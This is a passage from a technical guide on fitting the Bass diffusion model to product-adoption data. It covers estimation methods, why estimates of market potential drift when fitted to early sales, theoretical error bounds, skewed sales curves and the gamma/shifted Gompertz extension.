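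Data on compact discs also show that m can be estimated more precisely once adoption has nearly levelled off. Boswijk, Fok and Franses (2006), in *A New Multivariate Product Growth Model*, fitted a multi-country version of the Bass model to annual data from 1983 to 1996. By 1996, adoption in Japan had nearly stopped growing, at 0.947 on their scale, and the estimated ceiling was 0.941 with a standard error of 0.012. Adoption in the United States had reached 0.773 and was still climbing, and its estimated ceiling of 0.905 had a standard error ten times as large.

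### When there is no best estimate

Sometimes the software fails to converge, and the analyst tries other settings until it does. But a least-squares estimate may not exist. Marković and Jukić fitted the adoption curve itself, at the midpoint of each period, and proved that no such estimate exists if more than three data points lie exactly on an exponential growth curve.

If annual sales follow 10,000·e^(0.3t), with t in years, a Bass curve with m = 3.3 million, p = 0.003 and q = 0.297 comes close. After six years it gives sales of 54,300 a year, compared with 60,500 for the exponential. A curve with m = 33 million, p = 0.0003 and q = 0.2997 fits better, giving 59,300. The fit keeps improving however far m is raised, as long as p is lowered in proportion. Sales peak after 15 years on the first curve and after 23 on the second.

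Real data are never exactly exponential, so Marković and Jukić give a general condition: a least-squares estimate exists if and only if at least one Bass curve fits as well as the best exponential. They also prove that setting any upper limit on m guarantees that an estimate exists, and suggest basing the limit on management's judgment or the size of the relevant population. But if the search ends at the limit, the estimate of m is just the limit the analyst chose, and the forecast of the peak depends on it.

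If the market potential m is known from other evidence, the analyst can fix it and estimate only p and q by nonlinear least squares, as Lilien and colleagues describe in their technical note. This prevents the estimated market from growing without limit, but any error in the assumed m affects the estimates of both coefficients.

### Running the search

NLS and MLE need starting values, and with bad ones the program can get stuck or stop at a poor solution. The OLS estimates are a natural choice when their signs are right. Otherwise the analyst can start from typical annual values. Boswijk, Fok and Franses's printed program for EViews, an econometrics package, starts every country at p = 0.05, q = 0.3 and m = 1. A ceiling near 1 keeps the parameters on similar scales, which makes the search easier than when p is a few hundredths and m is several million. Dividing ordinary sales data by a rough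 guess at the market size has the same effect. Trying several starting points and comparing the sums of squared errors shows whether the program reaches one solution or several.

General statistics software is sufficient to estimate the parameters. *Exploring associations between micro-level models of innovation diffusion and emerging macro-level adoption* (2012) reports using Mathematica's nonlinear fitting function, on its default settings, to fit 360 adoption curves from a simulation of consumers in social networks. Each fit explained more than 98% of the variation.

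The fit is less reliable on incomplete real data. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted the Bass model to early solar adoptions with nls, R's standard function for nonlinear least squares. The estimates were p = 0.0005 and q = 0.046 per quarter, which put the peak in adoptions 24 years after the start of the series. Forecasts for the quarters left out of the fit were off by 47% on average, compared with 16% for the paper's own model of individual households' decisions. The paper attributes the Bass model's larger error to the early stage of the diffusion, which had not yet formed an S-shape.

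An ordinary search moves only toward lower squared error, so it can stop at a local minimum instead of the best fit. Genetic algorithms are designed to avoid this by keeping a population of candidate values for p, q and m, discarding those that fit badly and combining and randomly altering the rest over many rounds. Simulated annealing follows a single candidate but sometimes accepts a worse fit, with probability e^(−ΔL/T), where ΔL is the increase in squared error and T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. Langrené and colleagues describe both methods as ways to escape local minima.

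Venkatesan and Kumar (2002), in *A genetic algorithms approach to growth phase forecasting of wireless subscribers*, applied a genetic algorithm to the Bass model in a market that was still growing. Venkatesan, Krishnan and Kumar (2004), in *Evolutionary Estimation of Macro-Level Diffusion Models Using Genetic Algorithms*, compared the method with NLS more widely. When the data included the peak, the two methods gave similar estimates in simulations. When only sales before the peak were available, the genetic algorithm gave better forecasts than NLS, Kalman filters and hierarchical Bayesian models. When the data ran just up to the peak, NLS worked if it started from the genetic algorithm's estimates.

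A genetic algorithm is easiest to justify where nonlinear least squares (NLS) has stopped short of the lowest sum of squares. If both methods minimize the same sum of squares and both find the lowest point, their estimates are identical. A genetic algorithm also needs a range of allowed values for each parameter, and with early data those ranges may largely determine the estimates, as an upper limit on the market potential m does. Venkatesan and colleagues report that their estimates, unlike those from NLS, were unbiased and did not shift systematically as later sales were added. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) had already documented this drift in many NLS fits. A different search algorithm cannot remove the drift where it comes from the data rather than from a failed search.

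## Why estimates from early sales are unstable

Until a product's sales are close to their peak, a wide range of values for the market potential, m, fits the data almost equally well. An irregularity of 1% or 2% in a single year's sales can change which of these values the software reports.

### Two markets that look alike

One hypothetical product has m = 1 million, p = 0.01 and q = 0.40 per year, and another has m = 2 million, p = 0.005 and q = 0.395. The table gives their cumulative adoptions. The last column shows a product with the same launch rate and initial growth but no limit on its market.

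| End of year | m = 1 million | m = 2 million | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,200 | 12,200 | 12,200 |
| 2 | 30,100 | 30,200 | 30,300 |
| 3 | 55,800 | 56,400 | 57,000 |
| 4 | 92,000 | 94,200 | 96,400 |
| 5 | 141,700 | 147,900 | 154,600 |
| 6 | 207,000 | 222,700 | 240,500 |
| 8 | 384,200 | 454,600 | 555,000 |
| 10 | 591,400 | 802,400 | 1,241,100 |

The second market is twice the size of the first, yet its cumulative sales are only 1% higher after three years and 2% higher after four. Even the unlimited market is less than 5% ahead after four years. Sales in the fourth year alone are 36,300 for the first product and 37,800 for the second, and a price cut or a poor Christmas can easily change a year's sales by that 4% difference. The first product then peaks 9.0 years after launch at 105,000 adoptions a year, and the second after 10.9 years at 203,000. A manufacturer planning a factory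 in year four has to choose between these two forecasts with almost no evidence to favor either.

The reason is visible in the Bass equation, written as a function of cumulative sales S:

adoptions per year = pm + (q − p)S − (q/m)S²

The sales rate is 10,000 + 0.39S − 0.00000040S² for the first product and 10,000 + 0.39S − 0.00000020S² for the second. The launch rate pm and the growth rate q − p are identical, so the two products differ only in the last term, which depends on the market potential m. The ratio of the last term to the middle term is about equal to the share of the market that has already adopted. At the end of year three, the last term lowers the first product's sales rate by 4% and the second's by 2%. Sales from the first few years therefore give fairly good estimates of pm and q − p, but m appears only as a slight slowing of growth, which noise in the data can easily hide.

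If m doubles while pm and q − p stay the same, p halves. The peak then comes later by roughly ln 2/(p + q), or 1.7 years here, and is twice as high. Uncertainty about m therefore affects a capacity plan more than a forecast of the peak date.

Small errors in early sales can greatly change the market size estimated by Bass's regression. Applied to the first product's exact sales for years one to three, the regression gives a market of about 690,000, which is too low because of the time-interval bias. If third-year sales are 1% higher, a difference of 257 units, the estimate rises to 2.1 million, and if they are 1% lower, it falls to 430,000. If they are 2% higher, the squared term has the wrong sign and the regression gives no market size.

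Early sales data are ill-conditioned, meaning they carry too little information for the number of parameters, so very different parameter values fit almost equally well. A close fit therefore doesn't show that the estimates are reliable. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty early in an outbreak, and *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) notes that the parameters of a growth curve can differ in how uncertain they are even when the fitted curve follows the observations closely. It recommends models with few parameters for that stage.

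### How the estimates drift

Van den Bulte and Lilien's 1997 article is the standard marketing study of this problem. It starts from three patterns in published applications of the Bass model and similar models with an unknown ceiling. The estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last period in the data. The estimate of q tends to fall as the analyst adds later periods, and it tends to be lower where the estimated ceiling is higher.

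They first refitted the model by nonlinear least squares (NLS) to twelve innovations, adding later observations each time. On average, a 10% rise in the observed number of adopters came with a rise of roughly 5% in m, a fall of 10% in q and a rise of 15% in p. In the worked case with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, cumulative adoptions grow by a third between the end of year five and the end of year six, equivalent to about three successive 10% rises. If the average pattern held, that extra year of data would raise the estimate of m by about 16%, lower q by 27% and raise p by half. With a correct model and enough data, an extra year would barely change the estimates.

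Drift of this kind could mean that the Bass equation is wrong for these products. Van den Bulte and Lilien therefore ran a simulation in which the equation was right. They generated artificial sales from a Bass curve, added noise and fitted the model to longer and longer stretches. The estimates drifted by about as much as in the real series. They were also biased, and the bias depended on three conditions:

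- how much noise the data contain;
- how many data points there are;
- how far adoption at the end of the data still is from the true ceiling.

Statisticians call the last condition right censoring, because the data stop before the diffusion does and leave out the right-hand end of the curve. It explains the rule of thumb, repeated in *A genetic algorithms approach to growth phase forecasting of wireless subscribers*, that reliable estimation needs data that include the peak. By then nearly half of the eventual adopters have bought, and the slowdown needed to estimate m is at least as large as the noise.

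In conditions typical of marketing, Van den Bulte and Lilien found that NLS can underestimate m by 20% and p by 20%, and overestimate q by 30%. Suppose all three errors occur in full in the worked case, giving m = 800,000, p = 0.024 and q = 0.494. The forecast then peaks after 5.8 years at 108,600 adoptions a year, close to the true peak of 110,600 after 6.2 years. But for year twelve it gives 21,000 adoptions, about half the true figure of 40,600. The errors in m and q roughly cancel at the peak, because its height depends mostly on their product, but afterwards both errors lower the forecast. Van den Bulte and Lilien accordingly warn about long-term forecasts and any attempt to interpret the coefficients themselves.

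The simulation does not provide a simple explanation for the downward bias in m, but failed fits may be part of the cause. When noise hides the slowdown in growth, a finite estimate of m may not exist, as in the regression with third-year sales 2% higher. An analyst who discards those series keeps the ones in which noise exaggerated the slowdown, and these produce estimates of m that are too low.

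The Bass equation also omits factors that would tend to produce the same drift, with m rising and q falling as data accumulate. Van den Bulte and Lilien name population growth, economic and marketing variables, and differences between consumers. In tests on six innovations, they added free parameters to deal with this possible misspecification, and the drift became larger. Ill-conditioning would produce this result, because each extra parameter has to be estimated from the same few observations and leaves less information for the others. The omitted factors may still matter, but their effects cannot be measured from a short series of sales.

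*The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* reports that the drift also runs in opposite directions depending on the skew of the sales curve. The next section discusses this pattern. Anyone who needs the exact 1997 figures should also check the journal's erratum.

### A lower limit on the error

In *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) argue that unstable estimates have a more basic cause than the estimation method, which forecasters had long blamed. They name the correction by Boswijk and Franses among the attempts to repair the estimator. They first show that, without noise, an exact record of any stretch of a Bass curve, however short, determines all three parameters. They then add the least noise a real market could have, the randomness in when individual people buy, and calculate how much of the diffusion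 any method must observe before it can estimate m.

In their stochastic Bass model, people adopt one at a time. After k people have adopted, the waiting time until the next adoption is random, with an exponential distribution, and adoptions arrive at the rate

λ(k) = (pm + qk)(1 − k/m)

This is the ordinary Bass rate with k in place of the smooth cumulative total. Baek and colleagues make the problem easier by assuming that the forecaster already knows pm and q, so the only unknown is the m in the second bracket.

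Fisher information measures how sharply data discriminate between nearby values of a parameter. For an exponential waiting time, it equals the square of the proportional change in λ when m changes by one person:

information in the waiting time after k adoptions = k² / [m²(m − k)²]

The first adoptions contribute almost nothing, since k is small and m is large. Adding up the first n waiting times, with n much smaller than m, gives about n³/(3m⁴). The Cramér–Rao bound, a general theorem of statistics, says that the variance of an unbiased estimate cannot be smaller than one divided by the information. An unbiased estimate is one that is right on average. Hence

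standard error of m, as a fraction of m ≥ √3 × m / n^(3/2)

The right-hand side falls below 1 only when n is somewhat larger than m^(2/3). Before that point, even the best unbiased estimate of the market has a standard error at least as large as the market itself. For m = 1 million, m^(2/3) is 10,000, and the standard error falls to 100% of m at about 14,400 adopters and to 10% at about 65,000.

Baek and colleagues construct estimators for the other quantities, q and pm, that in most cases need fewer adoptions, which agrees with the two-market example. The exception is a product with almost no innovators, for which pm is hard to estimate but also has little effect on the forecast of m.

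### Two-thirds of the way to the peak

In a market of a million people, m^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1%, but a product that spreads purely by imitation may take years to reach that many adopters. Its early growth is exponential, so the time it needs to reach a given number of adopters is proportional to the logarithm of that number. The logarithm of m^(2/3) is two-thirds of the logarithm of m, and sales peak when a constant fraction of m has adopted. In a very large market, the product therefore reaches m^(2/3) adopters in about two-thirds of the time it takes to reach peak sales.

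This is the result for which the paper is best known, and it depends on a condition. The ratio p/q has to be of the order of 1/m or smaller. When p is larger, innovators supply the first m^(2/3) adopters quickly, and the forecaster does not have to wait for imitation to build up. Baek and colleagues write p/q as proportional to 1/m^α and give the limit for very large markets:

| Value of α | Point at which m^(2/3) people have adopted, as a fraction of the time to the peak |
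|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2/3 |
| between 1/3 and 1 | (α − 1/3)/α |
| 1/3 or less | 0 |

A typical durable falls in the last row. With p = 0.03, q = 0.38 and a million eventual adopters, q/p is 12.67 and α is about 0.18. The market reaches 10,000 adopters in under four months, which is 5% of the way to its peak at 6.2 years. In a market of this size, α exceeds one-third only if q/p exceeds 100. All eleven of Bass's original durables have lower ratios, and refrigerators have the highest of them.

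Assuming that pm and q are known understates how severe the limit is. With all three parameters unknown, the table shows the smallest standard error of m possible in the worked case, even if the exact date of every purchase is known.

| Data up to the end of | pm and q known | All three unknown |
|---|---|---|
| year 2 | 7% | 61% |
| year 3 | 3% | 16% |
| year 4 | 1% | 6% |

Annual totals carry less information than exact dates, so the smallest achievable errors are somewhat larger in practice. These errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the market's size, and in a country with 25 million eventual adopters, those in the last column fall to 12%, 3% and 1%. Chance variation in when individuals adopt makes m nearly impossible to estimate in the first two years of the worked case. From about year four, and earlier in a national market, this variation is probably too small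 to account for biases of 20% or for estimates of m that rise 5% with every 10% more adopters.

The rest of the error has to come from the recessions, shortages and price cuts that move many buyers at once, which Baek and colleagues' model and maximum likelihood both leave out. Forecasters of consumer durables will therefore seldom get their error close to the bound, and the claim that instability is a fundamental limit holds for these products in a weaker sense than the paper suggests.

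The bound does matter in small markets with very few innovators. The mammography series from the previous section has an estimated 111 eventual adopters, p = 0.0004 and q = 0.861, so q/p is far larger than m. The fitted curve reaches m^(2/3), or 23 adopters, after 7.4 years and peaks after 8.9. Even with pm and q known, the smallest possible standard error of m at 7.4 years is larger than m. Careful fitting would not have given a useful estimate of m from the sales record before adoption had nearly peaked.

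### The test on Amazon reviews

Baek and colleagues tested the theory on 100 randomly chosen Amazon electronics products, using weekly review counts as a proxy for sales. Each product had more than four years of reviews and more than 100 reviews by the fourth year. They estimated pm, q and m together by maximum likelihood from increasing amounts of data, with m capped at 100,000, and compared each estimate of m with the one from the full series.

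The average error stayed above the theoretical minimum, and where the errors were small it shrank at close to the predicted rate as reviews accumulated. None of these markets is larger than roughly 10,000 reviews, so individual chance matters much more than in national sales of refrigerators. The comparison also treats the final estimate as the truth. For a product still gathering reviews, that estimate is censored too, so the measured errors may be too small.

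Baek and colleagues tested how late in the diffusion forecasts become accurate using an epidemic model and American records of doctor visits for flu-like illness, rather than the product data. The records covered 100 combinations of region and season. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of the forecasts of the peak were off by more than 50%. At the peak itself, about 40% still were. When they gave the model the true size of the affected population, almost 90% of the forecasts made at the two-thirds mark were within 50% of the actual peak. In sales, this would be like knowing m and having to estimate only p and q.

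### Bringing in outside information on m

The theorem covers unbiased estimates that use only the adoption record, and a forecaster can drop both restrictions. Baek and colleagues recommend pulling the estimate of the population towards a value obtained elsewhere, and they did this in spring 2020 to forecast COVID-19 infections in regions within American states. Because the epidemic began at different times in different places, new infections had already peaked in some regions while they were still rising in others. They estimated the effective population in the regions past their peak, then used characteristics such as age, family size and urban density to estimate it in the regions where infections were still rising. Several weeks ahead, this method was much more accurate than fitting each region on its own. Close to the target date, the two were about equally accurate.

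A firm that launches a product in one country first can use that country's ceiling, as a share of households, to estimate the ceiling in later countries, provided the countries are similar enough. Baek and colleagues' method makes the same assumption about regions. The 2025 *Management Science* version of *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* puts more weight on added data sources and calculates how large a survey of blood samples must be to improve an epidemic forecast. The nearest equivalent for a new product is a survey of how many households could use it and afford it. A forecaster can also express such knowledge as a prior, a distribution for m chosen before the product has any sales data.

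An outside estimate of m can be useful without being exact. When early sales determine pm and q − p well, a value of m that is 20% too high raises the forecast peak by about 16% and delays it by about seven months in the worked case. With early sales alone, a 1% change in one year's sales was enough to move the estimate of m between 430,000 and 2.1 million.

### Refitting on growing windows

A forecaster can test how stable an estimate is by refitting the model to existing sales data, adding one period at a time. This takes a few minutes in any statistics program.

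1. Fit the model to the first five or six periods, then add one period at a time until the series is used up. Keep the method, the starting values and any limits on the parameters the same throughout. Where a limit on m is binding, mark that window as having no estimate.
2. For each window, record the estimates of m, p and q, the implied peak date and the cumulative adoptions so far.
3. Plot m and q against the last period in the window. Estimates that level off over the last three or four windows are a good sign. An m that keeps climbing while q keeps falling is the pattern in Van den Bulte and Lilien's data, and the next year's estimate will probably move the same way.
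4. Divide cumulative adoptions by the estimate of m, and compare the result with what sales are doing. In a Bass curve, less than half of the market has adopted at the peak. If sales are still rising and the ratio is above one half, the fitted curve has already turned down and the estimate of m is too low. If the ratio is 90%, annual sales should have fallen to about a third of their peak.
5. Treat an m close to sales to date as a warning unless sales really have collapsed. The colour television estimate that cumulative sales overtook within a year was of this kind.
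6. Fix m at half, double and four times its estimate, refit p and q each time, and compare the sums of squared errors. If doubling m barely worsens the fit, the data cannot tell the two markets apart, and the choice between them has to rest on evidence from outside the series.

Refitting can miss errors because estimates can settle early on a wrong value, for instance when the series includes replacement purchases, and because a short series has too few windows to show a trend. Seven annual observations give only two or three fits to compare. The sixth step is then the most informative, because it needs only one window. For the two products at the start of this section, the sums of squares for one million and two million buyers would be almost the same after four years of sales with ordinary noise.

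## Sales curves more skewed than the model allows

A sales curve is skewed when one side of its peak is longer than the other. Under right skew, sales rise quickly and decline slowly, and left skew is the reverse. A simple measure of skew is the share of eventual adopters who have bought by the peak. A share well below one half indicates right skew, and a share above one half indicates left skew.

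The Bass model has no free parameter for skew. If time is measured in units of 1/(p + q), so that u = (p + q)t, the solution becomes

F = (1 − e^(−u)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−u))

The market potential m sets the height of the curve, p + q sets its speed, and q/p alone sets its shape. The share of the market that has adopted by the peak is ½(1 − p/q), which can approach one half but never exceed it, so a Bass curve cannot be left-skewed. Once a forecaster matches the speed of a diffusion and the date of its peak, q/p is fixed and so is the skew, even if the sales data are skewed differently. Albert Bemmaor and Janghyuk Lee, in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, call any asymmetry beyond this "extra-Bass" skew.

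### Launches that break the shape

A Bass curve can describe sales that fall from the first day, but its hazard, the rate at which the remaining people buy, can only rise. For products with a devoted following, the hazard falls, because fans buy in the first weeks and the people who remain are harder to persuade. Van den Bulte and Joshi fitted a model with two groups of consumers to weekly sales of 19 music CDs. Their estimates for a Beastie Boys album imply that about a fifth of the eventual buyers bought in the first week, about 4% of the remaining people bought in each week after the first month, and about half had bought by week ten. A Bass curve with the same first-week sales and the same number of eventual buyers would have reached over 90% by then.

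Demand that builds up before a launch has the same effect. When companies began selling internet access to French households in 1996, many university users who had been online only at work signed up at once. New subscriptions then dipped in 1997 and rose again from 1998. If a firm can observe advance orders, Van den Bulte and Joshi suggest giving the enthusiasts an earlier starting date in the model than everyone else.

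Other products sell slowly for years and then take off. Chandrasekaran and Tellis, in *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, define takeoff as the dramatic increase in sales that separates a product's introduction from its growth. Differentiating the Bass adoption rate shows that adoptions grow at the proportional rate

q − p − 2qF

which is highest on launch day and falls from then on. A takeoff is a jump in the growth rate, so no values of p and q can produce one. Colour television, which sold slowly for a decade before its boom, is an example. A forecaster who fits the whole record of such a product gets a very small p and a curve that climbs smoothly through years when sales were flat. Starting the record at takeoff gives a better curve, but the resulting p is no guide to how long the next product will wait.

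The third departure is a mid-life slump in sales, which marketing researchers call a saddle. Chandrasekaran and Tellis counted a saddle when sales after takeoff fell for at least two years in a row, to at least 10% below their first peak. They found 148 saddles in data on 10 products in 19 countries, out of at most 190 cases. On average, the saddle began nine years after takeoff, when 30% of the market owned the product. Sales fell by 29% at their lowest point and took eight years to return to their old peak.

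A Bass curve has only one peak, so a forecaster using the model would mistake the start of a temporary slump for that peak. In the model, sales peak when just under half of the eventual adopters have bought, so a slump that starts at 30% ownership would suggest a ceiling of about 65% and a permanent decline in sales. Chandrasekaran and Tellis warn that managers who believe this may cut capacity and then miss orders when growth resumes. However, their sales figures include replacements, so part of the recovery may not come from new adopters.

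Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002), in *Riding the Saddle*, traced the slump to weak communication between an early market and the main market. In their simulations, more than half of the products had a slump when the two markets barely communicated, and fewer than 5% did when communication between them was nearly as strong as within each. Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues (2006), in *Blazing Saddles*, found a slump of at least a year in six of seven product categories, all but mobile phones. Their two-market model clearly explained four of the six.

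Chandrasekaran and Tellis compared this explanation with recessions and the arrival of new technology. For information and entertainment products, the evidence supported both the gap between markets and the arrival of new technology. For kitchen and laundry appliances, it supported recessions and new technology. German dishwasher sales, for instance, peaked in 1973 and fell in the recession of 1974. A curve that depends only on time since launch cannot predict a recession, however many parameters it has.

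### The gamma/shifted Gompertz model

For a curve with a single peak and the wrong skew, there is a direct remedy. Bemmaor (1994), in *Modelling the Diffusion of New Durable Goods*, showed that the Bass curve can arise from consumers who differ in their propensity to buy, and the same reasoning gives a more flexible curve. Suppose that nobody influences anybody else, and that a person's chance of having bought by time t follows a shifted Gompertz distribution:

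F(t | η) = (1 − e^(−bt)) × exp(−η·e^(−bt))

The first factor is the chance that an event with a constant rate b has happened by time t. The second factor starts at e^(−η) and rises to 1, so a person with a large η tends to buy late. With b = 0.41 per year, someone with η = 1 has a 77% chance of having bought by the end of year five. The chance is 17% for η = 12.67 and about 0.1% for η = 50.

Now let η vary across the population according to a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive quantities, with shape α and scale β. Its mean is αβ. To get the share of the whole population that has adopted, average the individual chances over η. Only the second factor contains η, and a standard result for the gamma distribution gives its average:

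average of exp(−η·e^(−bt)) = 1 / (1 + βe^(−bt))^α

Multiplying by the first factor yields the gamma/shifted Gompertz (G/SG) model:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + βe^(−bt))^α

With α = 1, b = p + q and β = q/p, this is exactly the Bass solution. The same curve can therefore come from imitation or from people who decide independently but differ in their propensity to buy, so q may not measure social influence.

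The parameter α affects the launch rate as well as the skew. The launch rate is b/(1 + β)^α, so with b = 0.41 and β = 12.67, as in the worked case, it falls from 11% a year at α = 0.5 to 3% at α = 1 and 0.2% at α = 2. The table shows the effect on the curve. The last two columns give the share adopted at the peak for larger values of β.

| α | Adopted by year 5 | Peak, years after launch | Adopted at the peak | Same, β = 50 | Same, β very large |
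|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% | none | – | 53% | 58% |
| 1 (Bass) | 33% | 6.2 | 46% | 49% | 50% |
| 2 | 13% | 8.0 | 44% | 44% | 44% |

Which tail α lengthens depends on β. When β is large, cumulative adoptions grow at a rate of about αb early on, and the number of people yet to adopt shrinks at a rate of about b late on. An α below 1 therefore makes the rise slower than the fall and lengthens the left tail, while an α above 1 lengthens the right tail. When β is small, the slow rise would have come before launch, so the sales curve doesn't include it. With α = 0.5 and β = 12.67, a market of one million starts at 110,900 adoptions a year, stays above 100,000 for five years and then declines. The long tail is on the right even though α is below 1.

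In *The Diffusion of Mobile Social Networking*, Bemmaor and Zheng (2018) describe α by its effect on the hazard. They define p as the launch rate and q as b − p, so the hazard always rises overall from p to p + q. When α = 1, it rises in a straight line as the product spreads. When α is above 1, it rises steeply and then flattens, as if early adopters had more influence than later ones. When α is between 0.5 and 1, it rises slowly at first and then faster. When α is below 0.5, the hazard first dips, and the sales curve can have two peaks, one of them on launch day. The G/SG model can therefore show a burst of early buyers followed by a lull, but not growth, a slump and a recovery, which would require two peaks after launch.

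### Drift in both directions

Extra skew can strengthen or reverse the drift that Van den Bulte and Lilien found, in which the estimates of m and p rise and the estimate of q falls as an analyst adds later data.

The reason is visible in how fast cumulative adoptions grow. In a Bass curve with a very small p, the growth rate is q(1 − F), a straight line that falls to zero at the ceiling. In a G/SG curve with a large β, it is about

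αb(1 − F^(1/α))

which is a straight line only when α = 1. An analyst who fits the Bass model is in effect drawing a straight line through a bent one, and the line tilts as more of the curve comes into view. The table draws it through two points of a noise-free curve.

| Line through the points where adoption is | Ceiling, α = 2 | q, α = 2 | Ceiling, α = 0.5 | q, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 62% of the true one | 1.63b | 340% | 0.51b |
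| 10% and 50% | 80% | 1.56b | 175% | 0.53b |
| 10% and 90% | 96% | 1.53b | 109% | 0.55b |

With α = 2, the estimated ceiling rises and q falls, as in Van den Bulte and Lilien's data. With α = 0.5, both move in the opposite direction.

Bemmaor and Lee tested this on data simulated from the G/SG model, varying the extra skew, the ratio q/p, the speed of diffusion and the amount of noise. They fitted the Bass model to longer and longer stretches of the simulated data, and did the same for 12 real series. In both cases, when the curve had extra right skew, the estimates of p and the ceiling fell and the estimate of q rose as more of the curve was included. With extra left skew, these changes reversed. Four of the real series, from their technical appendix, show how large the changes can be.

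| Series | Data used | Estimated ceiling, % of population | Estimated q | Final fitted peak | Actual peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioners | 32 to 35 years | 28.6 → 22.5 | 0.27 → 0.37 | 29.8 | 31 |
| Ultrasound | 11 to 14 years | 100 → 80 | 0.50 → 0.62 | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| CT scanners | 11 to 18 half-years | 30 → 41 | 0.62 → 0.37 | 9.8 | 9 |
| Clothes dryers | 25 to 29 years | 23 → 28 | 0.43 → 0.35 | 22.5 | 21 |

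Air conditioners and ultrasound show the pattern that Bemmaor and Lee attribute to right skew, yet their sales peaked later than the fitted curves did. That suggests a slow rise and a quick fall, which most people would call left skew. The mismatch is probably due to β. Bemmaor and Lee equate right skew with a more varied population, which in this model means an α below 1, because the spread of η relative to its mean is 1/√α. An α below 1 gives a long right tail when β is modest but a long left tail when β is large, and the fitted q/p runs into the hundreds or thousands for most of the 12 series. Whichever tail is longer, an α below 1 tends to lower the estimated ceiling and raise q as data accumulate.

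Even when Bemmaor and Lee fitted the correct model to simulated data, estimates of the ceiling m rose and those of q fell as they added data. For a product like CT scanners, skew adds to this drift. For air conditioners, skew pushes the estimates the other way and has the larger effect. For products in between, the two effects may roughly cancel, so an estimate of m that stays level as an analyst adds data can still be wrong.

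### What the extra parameter costs

The G/SG model has four parameters to estimate, one more than the Bass model. In Bemmaor and Lee's 12 series, it reduced the average error of fit by 27% but improved forecasts much less.

| Average absolute forecast error | Bass | G/SG | Series |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.05 | 4.65 | 12 |
| Two steps ahead | 5.85 | 5.61 | 11 |
| Three steps ahead | 6.43 | 7.51 | 9 |

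In the simulations, the G/SG model forecast better than the Bass model at all three horizons, but the G/SG model had generated the data. On the real series, its advantage shrank two steps ahead, and three steps ahead it was less accurate on average. These averages are fragile because each series has its own units, and the errors for CT scanners, about 30 to 40, outweigh the rest. Three steps ahead, the G/SG model was more accurate in six of the nine series. Its average was worse mainly because its error on an early hybrid corn series was 15.9, against 3.3 for the Bass model. Without that series, its average error would have been 6.5, against 6.8 for the Bass model. The extra parameter therefore usually improves forecasts a little but occasionally makes them much worse.

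Bemmaor and Lee found that ill-conditioning can make the G/SG estimates drift substantially more than the Bass estimates, even when the G/SG model is the true one. Early growth depends only on the product αb, so before the peak a market with b = 0.4 and α = 1 looks the same as one with b = 0.8 and α = 0.5. Estimating α and b separately requires data from after the peak.

A good fit is weak evidence that the model's estimate of the market is right. Bemmaor and Zheng fitted four versions of the model to monthly counts of people using social networks on their phones, covering 67 months in each of six countries. The versions were α = 0.5, the Bass model, α left free, and the limit in which α is infinite and everyone has the same η. For the United States, the estimated market was 95 million users with α free, 120 million for the Bass model, and 171 million in the infinite case, but the typical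 monthly error was between 1.10 and 1.13 million users in all four versions. For Spain, the infinite case gave an estimate of 71 million users, in a country of about 47 million people.

In the free version, α was 0.21 for the United States, which implies an early burst of users followed by a lull. Bemmaor and Zheng interpret this as a gap between early and later users. A simpler possible cause is that their method treats everyone already active in the first month, April 2007, as having joined that month, which alone raises the start of the curve.

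Bemmaor and Zheng therefore judged the versions by their forecasts, which they made from the 33rd month onwards for up to 18 months ahead. The infinite case did best in five of the six countries, which suggests right skew. The version with α free did badly, with a median error of 24% for the United States, compared with 5% to 6% for the Bass model, the infinite case and a simple straight line.

### When to use the G/SG model

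Before sales peak, the Bass model is the better choice, but the forecaster should treat skew as a source of uncertainty. The forecaster can fix α at 0.5, 1 and a large value such as 10, re-estimate the other parameters each time, and compare the resulting market sizes and peak dates. If they differ widely, the plan has to allow for the whole range. Any result that exceeds the number of possible buyers, like the Spanish one, can be discarded.

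It makes sense to let α vary once sales have been falling for several periods and the series has at least a dozen or so observations. That number is a judgment, not a tested threshold. Any nonlinear least-squares program will do, and R-universe's *diffusion*, a package for the statistical language R, fits both models. The Bass estimates with α = 1 make natural starting values. The G/SG model is worth keeping if it passes three checks:

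- The estimate of α differs from 1 by clearly more than its standard error.
- It stays on the same side of 1 as the analyst adds periods.
- The model beats the Bass model on periods left out of the fit, at the horizon the decision requires.

The third check will often favour the G/SG model for forecasting the next period's sales. A large gap between the two forecasts three or more periods ahead is a reason to distrust both.

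A product whose sales start with a burst of purchases by fans, or slump partway through its life, needs a different kind of model. Van den Bulte and Joshi compared their model, which divides consumers into two groups, with the Bass and G/SG models. They used the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, on which a difference of 10 points is strong evidence for the better-scoring model. On the CDs, the two-group model beat the Bass model by an average of 59 points and the G/SG model by 44. On eight other series, all with one pronounced hump, the G/SG model beat the two-group model by about two points.

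## Allowing for differences between consumers

The G/SG model produces a Bass curve from people who never influence one another, so an S-shaped sales curve has two possible explanations. People may copy earlier buyers, which marketing researchers call social contagion. Or they may decide independently but differ in income or need, so that some buy years before others, which is called heterogeneity. A forecaster needs to know which explanation is right because the two imply different sales once a price stops falling or a firm gives away samples to encourage word of mouth.

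### An S-curve without imitation

Suppose each household buys a product as soon as the price falls to the most it is willing to pay, and ignores everyone else. The price starts at $557 and falls by 9.5% a year. The median household would pay $300, and the middle half would pay between $230 and $392. If the logarithms of these thresholds follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, the share of households that have bought by time t is

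F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g/s)(t − T)))

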